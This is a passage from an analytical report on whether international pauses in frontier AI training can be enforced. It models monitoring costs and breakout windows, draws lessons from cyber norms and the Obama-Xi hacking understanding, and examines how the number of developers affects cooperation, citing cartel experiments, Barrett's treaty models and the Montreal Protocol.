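As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to copy and must rely mostly on its own slower research. A six-month lead can therefore take much longer than six months to erase. Gan uses a catch-up time of 12 months, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. This figure implies that diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured that share. If it is lower, the follower must be doing more of its own research to keep pace, and it would catch up sooner.

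### What it costs to deter a breakout

Inspections in the model produce evidence of a breach at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that they catch a breach within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they catch it in time, the other side restarts and the cheater gets R, its payoff from a race. Otherwise it gets T. Complying is at least as good when

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

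Gan's payoffs are those of developers A and B (C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0), so ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a window of 12 months, inspectors need to produce only 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. That gives them a 32% chance of catching a breach in time. This is just enough, because a breach with a 32% chance of yielding 1.0 and a 68% chance of yielding 3.2 has an expected payoff of 2.5, the same as compliance.

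At this threshold, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. The agreement is safe only as long as both governments judge that a breakout is not worth the risk, and a leader who overestimated the gains and attempted one would probably succeed. Reducing the chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

Countries will also accept monitoring only if its burden doesn't exceed their gain from an agreement. Each country's burden is ηm, where m is the number of findings a month and η is set at 27, and its gain before monitoring is C − R = 1.5. It will therefore accept at most (C − R)/η, or 0.056, findings a month. Even if both countries accepted that maximum, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time.

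A shorter window raises the amount of monitoring needed for deterrence but not the amount the countries will pay for. The two amounts are equal when the window is 6.89 months. If it is any shorter, inspections good enough to deter a breach cost more than the agreement is worth.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

A ban on training stronger models does not stop anyone from buying chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute. A secret program launched a year into the pause therefore does its own research twice as fast as one launched at the start. The gap between the two countries' models looks the same as when they signed, but the follower could close it in less time. The table shows how this affects the agreement.

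| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for adequate inspections. The agreement stops being supportable at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Gan describes this time limit by saying that agreements have a clock. The limit is a serious problem for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a five-year pause.

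An inspection standard can also go out of date. A rule that inspectors must find any breach within a year would be adequate at the start of the pause. But if the follower began cheating in month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, the follower would already have overtaken the leader, even though the inspectors had met the standard.

### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time, within a planned pause of 36 months.

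| Change from the main example | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |
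| Rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

If restarting takes just two months, the agreement ends eight months sooner. Time spent ruling out a false alarm would have the same effect, so checking before retaliating helps rivals avoid mistakes but also shortens their agreement.

Closer rivals also have less time to answer a breach. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the window would need to be only 3.45 months, so these two rivals could at least begin an agreement.

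When the rivals are exactly equal, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once. How long the agreement lasts then depends on how big a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead takes nine months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts until month 5.7, compared with month 12.4 if it takes a year.

Widening the United States' lead before negotiating, for instance by restricting China's access to chips, could make an agreement easier or harder to sustain. A follower with less compute would need longer to catch up. But the leader might also expect to win more of the control in a race, and the follower would then have less to gain from an agreement that divides control in the same way. If the leader's share in a race is 55% instead of 50%, the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 10.8, and at 60% it falls to 2.9. Gan does not estimate which effect would be stronger.

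### How far to trust these dates

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. Under the same formulas, raising the value of control over AI from 4 to 8 would bring the end forward to about month 11. Raising the value of survival from 1 to 2 would postpone it to about month 31. But once the value of survival passed 3, the game would become a game of chicken, and no amount of monitoring could make the threat to race credible.

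Something similar happens when Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the model's own simulations, which give an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3% after a full 36-month pause. At first, a race is so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, monitoring costs too much. An agreement between countries with a realistic fear of a race could therefore be weakest in its first months, which is when it looks strongest in the model's main example.

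The meaning of "decisive" matters just as much. The main example treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, but in the simulation, a leader that never detects the breach and restarts on schedule after 36 months still wins the race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower overtakes after 12 months, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research is much slower than the leader's. Breaking out is therefore worthwhile for the follower only if a temporary lead is useful, perhaps for a campaign of cyberattacks. If only finishing first matters, the leader has more than those 12 months to respond.

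The follower also has to worry about a secret advance by the leader. Gan fixes the window for answering one at 12 months, although the leader's compute grows too. If the window shrinks from 12 months as compute grows, the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

Monitoring in the model costs only money. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that the secrets inspectors learn can be a greater obstacle. This obstacle would grow as the pause goes on, because inspections have to become more searching. If either country, to protect its secrets, refused any inspections that produced more than 0.04 findings a month, the agreement would fail after about eight months, however cheap the inspections were.

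Gan also assumes that every finding is true and that the payoffs stay the same from one review to the next. As in the last-round problem, two governments that expected their agreement to collapse in month 19 would value it less in month 17, and one might leave before the other could. If they instead expected to renew the agreement repeatedly, they would have more to lose by breaking it.

Even when all the conditions hold, it remains an equilibrium for both sides to race. Passing Gan's test shows that an agreement could work, but the two governments would still have to convince each other that it will.

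### Whether progress can speed up suddenly

Gan's model assumes smooth progress, but research can also speed up within months. The best evidence is OpenAI's pretraining loss, which Cotra and Denain estimate has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the speed-up could be from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend.

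In Gan's model, a fourfold increase in the speed of the follower's own research would have the same effect as two years of compute growth. The follower would start out needing 5.7 months to catch up instead of 12, and an agreement could not begin at the baseline monitoring cost.

That comparison probably exaggerates the danger. Loss does not measure the speed of research directly, and the figures come from a leading American company rather than a follower. Techkoll reports that two broader indexes of AI capability, from Epoch AI and METR, show no similar break in 2026. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs to work through a problem, and improving at this can raise test scores with little change in loss. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

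The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of measurement, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text.

*gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (gw, 2026), offers another explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research and compute at once. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved sharply by GPT-6.2.

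If gw is right, the fast rate may not last, so the time available to answer a breach may not keep shrinking. But gw's account also suggests that a country that broke a pause could advance quickly. During its accidental stall, OpenAI kept collecting chips and ideas until it could use them together. By gw's estimate, it then needed only five to six months to get from the first model of its recovery to GPT-6.2. A country that paused would be collecting chips and ideas for years.

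### Keeping the window open

The most direct remedy is to limit the growth of compute as well as its use. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing, its catch-up time would stop falling, and the clock in Gan's model would stop. Companies would resist, because they use the same chips to serve customers and a pause on training would not reduce demand for existing models. Inspectors would also have to find any undeclared chips.

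A cap on compute would not stop developers from storing up better methods, and AI could help them find more. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers whether AI that improves AI could keep accelerating progress with compute held fixed. AI labor has already roughly doubled the pace of research without running short of compute, which Davidson takes as evidence against the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck. But a shortage could still appear later, and some new methods may work only at larger scales. A cap would therefore slow progress but might not stop it unless the agreement also restricted research.

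Cheaper monitoring helps more than any other change in Gan's main example, and a faster response helps too. To respond faster, a country could keep its staff, chips and plans ready to restart within days. But a team that is ready to answer a breach is equally ready to commit one, and a rival may not be able to tell which it is preparing for.

The two countries could also commit to the same safety research during the pause. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, bringing the follower's safety research up to the leader's level reduces the risk of catastrophe by about a third. In the example, that reduction raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Breaking the agreement becomes less tempting and monitoring becomes more valuable, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. The agreement still lasts longer if checking the safety work adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring. The calculation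 assumes that safety research never makes models more capable. In practice, a better method for finding a model's mistakes may also help its developer train a more capable model, so inspectors would have to monitor the safety program too.

A scheduled restart deters breaches in the last part of any pause, because once the time remaining is shorter than the follower's catch-up time, a follower working in secret cannot overtake the leader before the leader resumes work. In the 36-month example, this deterrent begins at month 31.8, almost 13 months after inspections stop deterring a breach. Gan's figures imply that a pause of about 25 months would have no such gap, if the payoffs stayed the same, because the restart would already deter a breach by the time monitoring became too expensive.

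A shorter pause leaves less time for safety research. The simulated risk of catastrophe is 7% after a 24-month pause that both sides keep, compared with 2.3% after 36 months. Both figures assume that the first country to finish can prevent the other's AI from causing a catastrophe. If it cannot, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%, because the other country still completes its less careful program.

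## Why restraint in cyberspace has been weak

Governments agreed on rules for cyberspace in 2015, but there are no inspectors to find breaches, and governments have often responded to breaches years late or not at all. This record is relevant to AI because cyber weapons, like AI models, are software that states can develop in secret. A pause in AI development would need inspectors to find breaches and governments to respond in time.

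### Eleven norms and no enforcer

In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for the use of information technology (UN GGE, 2015). Under these norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure or attack the teams that handle computer emergencies, and they should take reasonable steps to stop malicious tools from spreading. The UN General Assembly welcomed the group's report without a vote and called on all members to be guided by it (Kastelic, 2026, *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*).

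The infrastructure norm is weaker than it sounds because it covers only intentional damage that already violates a state's obligations under international law, and states disagree about what those obligations are. In testimony to a congressional commission, *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, Segal (2022) explains that the United States sees no absolute ban on operations that touch another country's networks. China would call even operations with small effects violations of its sovereignty.

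Although states had already agreed on what none of them should do in cyberspace, the next expert group failed to agree on a report in 2017, largely because its members disagreed about a victim's use of self-defense and countermeasures. Cuba argued that endorsing these responses would militarize cyberspace, a view that Russia and China share.

Between 2021 and 2025, a working group open to all UN members heard more than 800 statements on norms but agreed on no new ones. Russia, Cuba, Iran and a few others wanted a binding treaty. The United States and its allies replied that the real problem was states not complying with existing rules.

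In 2026 the UN replaced these temporary groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia again called for legally binding agreements at the body's first full session in July. Its two specialized groups are due to meet for the first time on December 7. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* notes that the body decides by consensus, which in effect gives every state a veto. A government accused of a breach could therefore block any collective finding against it. Any state can also keep out independent experts by objecting to their organization, without giving a reason. States blocked 50 of the first 92 organizations that applied to take part.

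### A promise not to steal for companies

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced a narrower commitment that neither the US nor the Chinese government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015).

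The Obama-Xi agreement left most hacking untouched. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, notes that both leaders tacitly accepted hacking for national security and never said where the dividing line was. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* argues that both governments wanted to stay free to steal intellectual property for purposes other than commercial advantage. When Chinese hackers were suspected of breaking into the US government's personnel office, the director of national intelligence even said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did".

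China made the promise under pressure. In April 2015, Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on anyone who profited from cyber theft. That summer, news reports suggested he was ready to use it against Chinese state-owned companies and senior officials, just before Xi's first state visit. China sent a senior official to negotiate. Obama did not withdraw the threat afterward. He told reporters that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015).

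The United States said it did not steal secrets for its companies, so it had nothing to give up and could not respond to a breach by doing the same. It could respond to renewed theft only with penalties in another field, such as trade, where it had other interests to protect. An AI developer, by contrast, can respond to a rival's breach by racing.

### Whether the understanding reduced theft

The best count of Chinese intrusions comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. It counted successful remote entries into victims' networks, using data from its investigations, monitoring service and security products. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it found 262 intrusions, 182 of them against American organizations.

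FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that FireEye counted more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. An intrusion that lasted several months was counted in each month, so the numbers would also have fallen if victims had learned to expel hackers sooner.

FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding, so something else must have started it. American pressure fits the timing well, since the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking in May 2014. China's military reorganization explains less of the decline, because the new force that took over the military's cyber units was created only on the last day of 2015. However, Xi had been cracking down since 2012 on officials who used state resources for their own ends, which may have stopped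 some unauthorized hacking.

The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Segal and Laskai suggest in *A New Old Threat* that China was moving the work from easily detected military units to more skilled hackers in its Ministry of State Security, and had never meant to give up commercial theft. But they also report that as Chinese attacks fell in the United States, they increased in other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia. FireEye describes one group that apparently stopped attacking American organizations but kept breaking into organizations in Taiwan, India and Japan. Better concealment would not easily explain that difference, so at least some of the restraint toward the United States was probably deliberate.

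China's restraint under the 2015 agreement did not last. In Axios' *China broke hacking pact before new tariff fight* (2018), Dmitri Alperovitch of the security company CrowdStrike said that China had expanded its hacking for intellectual property throughout 2017. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, though the South China Morning Post reports that he also said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement was made. A month later, the Justice Department charged two hackers, who allegedly worked with China's Ministry of State Security, with breaking into companies that manage data for other firms and so gaining access to clients in at least a dozen countries. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said that the alleged hacking violated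 China's 2015 promise.

The terms were vague enough to dispute. FireEye watched hackers collect files on navigation software at an American technology company between August 2015 and March 2016. Such software has both military and commercial uses, and outsiders could not tell which the hackers had in mind. According to Burke, the Trump administration made commercial and national security spying harder to distinguish by treating economic security as part of national security, which gave China a justification for doing the same.

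Segal and Laskai suggest another reason the theft resumed. By 2018 the United States was imposing tariffs on China, restricting its investments and blocking its telecommunications companies, so Chinese leaders may have seen little to gain from keeping the promise. The threat of a penalty deters a state from breaking a promise only if the state can avoid the penalty by keeping the promise.

### What happened after major attacks

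In December 2015, six months after the UN experts finished their negotiations, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In October 2020, the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so a trial is unlikely.

The charges also covered NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies worldwide in June 2017. Segal and Laskai report that seven governments jointly blamed Russia for it in February 2018. Eight months is quick for a joint attribution. After Rosenstein announced the US charges, the European Union took almost four months to issue a statement of concern, which did not name China. It took almost two years to impose travel restrictions on one of the two hackers and a suspected associate.

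In the Salt Typhoon campaign, hackers linked to China broke into American and foreign telecommunications companies and a state's Army National Guard network. The Trump administration halted planned sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security to protect a trade truce, according to a Financial Times report cited by NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025). As of December 2025, the administration had not publicly responded to the hacks, according to Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025).

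Unlike the attack on Ukraine's grid, Salt Typhoon, one of the largest known hacking campaigns against the United States, may not have broken any agreed rule. The hackers seem to have been spying rather than damaging infrastructure or stealing for companies, so the campaign fell mostly outside the limits the two countries had agreed on.

### Why a breach costs so little

Investigators can often establish that an intrusion occurred long before they can show who was responsible. FireEye looks at clues such as the language settings in malicious software and the hours the hackers work. It says it never has a "smoking gun", and a careful attacker can plant false clues. The accuser may also have reasons to keep quiet. The United States was slow to accuse China publicly, partly because the evidence would have revealed how it traces hackers. Coe and Vaynman found a similar conflict between proof and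 secrecy in arms control.

Governments have not agreed on who should judge the evidence of responsibility for a cyberattack. The 2015 expert report states that accusations against states should be substantiated, and that the fact that an attack came from a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. China, Cuba and Pakistan have since proposed an international body to decide such cases. The United States, Germany and France think each state should decide for itself who is responsible. Neutral countries might find an international body more convincing, but it would need the secret evidence that accusers are reluctant to share.

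Governments can also act through others. FireEye's 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic hackers and criminals, and the company often could not tell how much the state directed them. The 2015 understanding forbids only theft that a government "knowingly" supports, so officials have a reason not to ask what their contractors are doing. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) argues that such ambiguities created a gray zone around the norm.

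The tools are just as hard to limit. Inspectors can count missiles, but an attack program is a file that its owner can easily copy. Showing it to inspectors would also help defenders fix the flaw it exploits, making the program nearly useless. When Chinese hackers learned in 2021 that Microsoft was about to fix a flaw in its Exchange email servers, they scanned almost the entire internet for vulnerable machines while the flaw was still open, according to Segal. Negotiators have therefore restricted targets and purposes instead of tools, so a violation becomes visible only after an attack, if at all.

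Delay and doubt mean that a penalty has to be large to deter anyone. Suppose a theft brings a gain of g, the victim identifies the culprit with probability q, and a penalty F follows k years later. The theft is worthwhile unless

qδ^kF ≥ g.

If q is 50%, the delay is two years and δ is 0.9 a year, the penalty must be about 2.5 times the gain. If there is also only an even chance that the victim's government will impose it, the penalty must be about five times the gain. Actual penalties have been much smaller. One commission estimated that intellectual property theft costs the United States more than $300 billion a year, and that China is responsible for 50 to 80% of it. Even if China gained only a tenth of what its share costs the United States, it would gain at least $15 billion a year. The United States responded mostly by indicting hackers who would probably never face a court. Segal concluded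 in 2022 that indictments and public accusations had neither deterred nor slowed Chinese operations.

Most governments with good hackers want to keep using them. In 2018 the Pentagon adopted a strategy of disrupting attacks at their source, which requires access to other countries' networks. On national security spying, the United States and China seem closer to deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma, because each would apparently rather have both countries spy than neither. Better attribution would therefore not lead them to agree to stop.

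### What weak norms still achieve

Segal thinks the UN talks are better at defining acceptable behavior among allies than at restraining adversaries. That is modest but useful, because a penalty imposed by many countries is harder to escape than one imposed by the United States alone. In 2021, the European Union, Britain, Canada and, for the first time, NATO joined the United States in responding to the Exchange attack. Their responses differed in strength, and NATO only acknowledged that some of its members had blamed China.

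A public promise also gives accusers a standard that the accused government has already accepted. Rosenstein could quote China's commitment instead of an American law that China had never recognized. Two months after the summit, the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, endorsed almost the same wording, which Burke doubts they would have done without the bilateral understanding. By the time Rosenstein spoke, China had also made similar promises to Australia, Canada and Britain.

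Sanctions do not require norms. Obama signed his sanctions order before either the UN norms or the understanding with China existed. The norms mainly make it easier to persuade other governments to join in, but Segal expects many to hesitate because they depend on trade with China and fear retaliation.

The UN process has also produced a directory of officials whom governments can contact in a crisis. A quick call could keep a government from retaliating for something that criminals did without official support, but the directory cannot stop a deliberate attack.

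### How far AI resembles cyberspace

EU Cyber Direct argues that governments can no longer treat cybersecurity and AI separately, because AI makes attacks cheaper and faster and may act with autonomy that the norms' drafters did not foresee. The chair of the Global Mechanism also co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on AI governance. But the two fields can overlap and still have different enforcement problems.

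Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" for arms control contains cyber weapons and probably AI too, which suggests that restraint on AI may be as weak as restraint in cyberspace. Baker and colleagues give more reason for hope, because half of their methods for checking AI agreements rely on the advanced chips needed for training. Those methods would be useless against malware, which an attacker can write on an ordinary laptop.

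| | Cyber operations | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can find | The damage, if the victim notices it | The data center |
| What is hard to establish | Who was responsible | What the chips are computing |
| Who can do it | States, contractors and criminals | A few large developers |
| Possible answer to a breach | Indictments, sanctions, counterattacks | Resuming training |
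| What one hidden breach may gain | Secrets or temporary disruption | Possibly a lasting lead |

Attribution is much less of a problem in AI training than in cyberspace. Inspectors would have difficulty finding a forbidden training run, but if they found one in a large data center, they would usually know whom to blame, because the center's location and owner are known. Rivals could also punish a breach by resuming their own training, without having to put a trade deal at risk.

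Countries would have less time to respond to a broken AI agreement than they have had to respond to hacking. In Gan's main example, a country that broke a pause could overtake its rival in 12 months, while the European Union took almost two years to impose travel restrictions on two hackers. A stolen trade secret seldom settles a rivalry between great powers, so the United States could survive a poorly enforced promise in 2015. If an equally weak agreement on AI failed even once, there might be no chance to repair it.

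Vague wording would weaken restraint in AI as much as it has in cyberspace. A ban on training models "with the intent" of gaining a military advantage would lead to the same arguments as the 2015 understanding, whereas a limit on the size of training runs would avoid them.

It also matters whether an agreement covers how developers train models or how people use them. Anyone with a copy of a model can use it in secret, and a government can hire contractors to do so, much as it can with malware. A promise not to use AI for certain attacks would therefore have most of the weaknesses of the cyber norms. A limit on frontier training has better prospects as long as training needs thousands of advanced chips. As better methods reduce that number, more groups will be able to train dangerous models where inspectors do not know to look, and AI will become more like cyberspace.

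## How the number of capable actors matters

When there are only two rivals, each can watch the other closely and knows whom to blame for a breach. As more parties become able to take the prohibited action, it becomes more likely that one of them will. Each party also gets a smaller share of the benefits of restraint, and breaches become harder to trace and punish.

### One breach among many

Suppose each party to an agreement has a 95% chance of complying, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them comply is 90% with two parties, 74% with six and 60% with ten. For ten parties to reach 90%, each would need a 99% chance of complying.

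Real parties do not act independently. A new training method that tempts one developer would probably tempt others at the same time, so breaches would tend to happen together, and the chance that nobody breaches would be higher than 60%. But one developer's breach can also provoke breaches by others that would have complied.

The effect of one breach depends on what the agreement covers. A country that keeps burning coal adds a little to global warming, but the other countries' cuts still do some good. A developer that built superintelligence during a pause could make everyone else's restraint useless.

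### A smaller share for each

Economists have studied the effect of smaller shares in cartels, whose members agree to produce less and so keep prices high. A cartel harms its customers, but its members face much the same problem as developers that agree to hold back. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter of lecture notes, considers n identical firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. Each keeps to an equal share of the most profitable total until one firm exceeds its share, and from then on they all compete. The cartel holds if

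δ ≥ (n + 1)² / [(n + 1)² + 4n].

This is the condition for grim trigger, (T − C)/(T − R), with the cartel's payoffs filled in. The table sets the cartel's joint profit at 100. Its last column applies to perfectly patient firms that need a year to respond to a breach.

| Firms | Each firm's profit if all hold back (C) | Profit from cheating alone (T) | Profit if all compete (R) | Lowest δ | Highest monthly chance that dealings end |
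|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 56 | 44 | 0.53 | 5% |
| 6 | 17 | 34 | 8 | 0.67 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 3 | 0.75 | 2% |

Cheating on a cartel raises a firm's profit by an eighth when there are two firms and triples it when there are ten. Each of the ten firms earns only a tenth of the cartel's profit, so a cheater has little to lose in the first round and most of a market to gain. Open competition is also much worse for ten firms than for two, which makes the punishment for cheating harsher, but not by enough to offset the larger gain.

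People in experiments also find restraint harder in larger groups. In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) had subjects play firms in markets of two to five. Each group stayed together for 25 rounds, and subjects chose how much to produce in each round. Some pairs colluded by holding their output down. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for firms that each pursue their own profit, and groups of four or five never colluded.

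Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds. Markets with two firms gradually became more collusive, but even over that many rounds, no market with four firms became permanently collusive. Average output in the four-firm markets stayed above the self-interested level.

Other experiments mostly agree, according to the survey in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, though in one of them the difference between two firms and three was not statistically significant among managers. The evidence is mainly about players who cannot communicate. Governments can negotiate, so restraint may still hold among four of them.

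### Finding and punishing the culprit

In the cartel model, every firm sees what the others produce. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, points out that enforcement usually depends on whether observers can see individual choices or only the total. If two firms agree to limit output and the price collapses, the innocent firm knows who cheated, but if ten firms agree, an innocent firm can't tell which of the others did. Inspectors who found thousands of AI chips missing from a dealer's records would have the same difficulty, because any of the parties could have bought them.

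False alarms also become more common as the number of parties grows. If each compliant party has a 2% chance of being wrongly accused in a review, at least one false alarm will occur in 4% of reviews with two parties and 18% with ten. An agreement that collapsed at the first accusation would last about 25 reviews on average with two parties, but five or six with ten.

Retaliation can also spread to parties that did nothing wrong. Oye gives the example of the alliances of 1914, under which retaliating against one member meant retaliating against all. A penalty that hits only the offender, such as cutting off its supply of chips, avoids this problem.

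### The smallest group that gains

The hockey helmets in Schelling's title come from a story in *Newsweek*. In 1969 a blow from a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, but most players still did not wear helmets. Some thought a helmet would make them play worse, and others feared ridicule. One player said he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He admitted that this was foolish and added that nobody would mind if the league forced everyone to wear one. Another player, Don Awrey, vowed to start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said, but Schelling notes that he had not done so, as television viewers in Boston knew.

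A rule can remove the embarrassment of restraint as well as the disadvantage. A hockey player who chose to wear a helmet might look timid, but a baseball player whose league requires one doesn't. Investors might likewise see weakness in a company's voluntary pause, but not in a pause that the law imposed on every company.

If enough rivals hold back, they can all gain from it even if nobody else joins them. Schelling uses k for the smallest number of rivals for which this is true. Outsiders do even better, because they share the benefits without holding back themselves.

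Suppose there are ten developers. Each one that holds back makes the world safer, which raises every developer's payoff by 1, including its own, but holding back also lowers its own payoff by 4.5. One developer that holds back alone loses 3.5. Four that hold back together lose 0.5 each, but five gain 0.5 each, so k, the smallest number that gain by holding back together, is 5. When five hold back, the other five gain 5 each. If all ten held back, each would gain 5.5.

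Whether outsiders can spoil the group's gain depends on the group's goal. Schelling contrasts whalers who limit their catch with whalers who pay for a lighthouse. If enough outsiders hunt without limit, no group can gain by limiting its catch. But a lighthouse can be worth its cost to the whalers who pay for it, no matter how many others use it for free.

AI resembles the lighthouse case if the main danger is that the leading developers cut corners to stay ahead of one another. The leaders could then make themselves safer by slowing down together, even if developers far behind them did not. AI resembles the whaling case if any developer that reaches a certain capability could cause a catastrophe, because the leaders' restraint would then only delay the catastrophe.

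### Why large treaties tend to be shallow

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that only small groups can be expected to cooperate fully without coercion. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1997) proves a version of this claim for treaties between identical countries with payoffs like those of the ten developers.

In Barrett's model, the number of members settles at k, which is five in this example. If one of the five left, the other four would lose by holding back, so they would stop. The departing member's payoff would then fall from 0.5 to 0, so each member stays. A sixth developer stays out because it would give up 4.5 by joining and gain only 1.

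All ten developers would join only if k were 10, which requires each to give up between 9 and 10 by restraining itself. If each gave up 9.5, a full agreement would hold, but each would gain only 0.5 from it. When each gives up 4.5, a full agreement would be worth 5.5 to each developer, but it would not hold. In one of Barrett's own examples, as many as 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each gives up 149 to receive 150. Large treaties therefore tend either to offer their members little or to be unstable.

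Repeated dealings do not solve this problem, because punishing a breach also harms the parties that carry out the punishment. Suppose one of ten developers cheats, then makes amends by holding back for a round while the other nine advance. Each of the nine gets 1 in that round, but would get 5.5 if they forgave the offender and all ten resumed restraint at once. They would rather forgive, so the threat of punishment does not deter cheating. With two parties the threat is credible, because if A cheated, B would get 3.2 by advancing alone for a round while A held back to make amends, compared with 2.5 for forgiving A immediately.

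Barrett also finds that a strong norm of keeping promises would add little. Such a norm binds only states that sign a treaty, and no norm obliges a state to sign. Inspections can detect cheating by members, but they cannot make outsiders join either.

The model is less discouraging for AI than it first appears. It describes when every party will cooperate fully, and offers little information about agreements among only some of them. It also gives all parties equal weight, whereas the leading AI developers matter far more than the others, so an agreement among a few of them could achieve much of what a universal one would.

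### How the Montreal Protocol kept its members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has achieved a great deal with nearly every country as a member. It is phasing out the chemicals that do the most harm to the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change did much worse. The United States never ratified it, and Canada, which did, was about 30% above its emissions target in 2005.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty must get countries to join, make them comply and require them to change their behavior substantially. Meeting one of these requirements often makes another harder to meet. After the United States rejected Kyoto, for example, Canada and Japan insisted on more generous credit for their forests before ratifying it, so the treaty kept both countries but required less of them.

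The Montreal Protocol bans its members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals, and products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Members never had to impose the ban because the threat of it was enough to bring countries in. The threat was credible because the ban would also have kept production from moving to nonmembers. The Kyoto Protocol's main penalty was a deduction from the offender's next emissions limit, but the offender could refuse to accept that limit or negotiate a higher one in advance. Montreal also made joining cheaper for poorer countries by covering their costs from a fund, to which rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

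But the Montreal Protocol addressed an easier problem. Barrett notes in an earlier paper that the benefits of banning the chemicals so far exceeded the costs that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did, so these countries did not face a prisoner's dilemma. The treaty had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving, so its success is weaker evidence of what trade measures can do when the most powerful parties are tempted to cheat.

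An AI agreement could similarly deny outsiders advanced chips, cloud computing and access to the best models. Members would have a reason to carry out this threat, since an outsider with fewer chips would make slower progress. But chip companies would lose sales and lobby for exceptions. The threat would have less effect on China, because the United States already restricts its access to advanced chips. A promise to lift those restrictions might give China more reason to join.

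### Counting AI developers

As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the strongest public models. There are six serious competitors if we add Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and ten under a looser definition that includes xAI, Alibaba, Zhipu and the French company Mistral. If each developer is independently 95% likely to comply, the chance that all of them do is 86% for the leading three and 60% for the ten.

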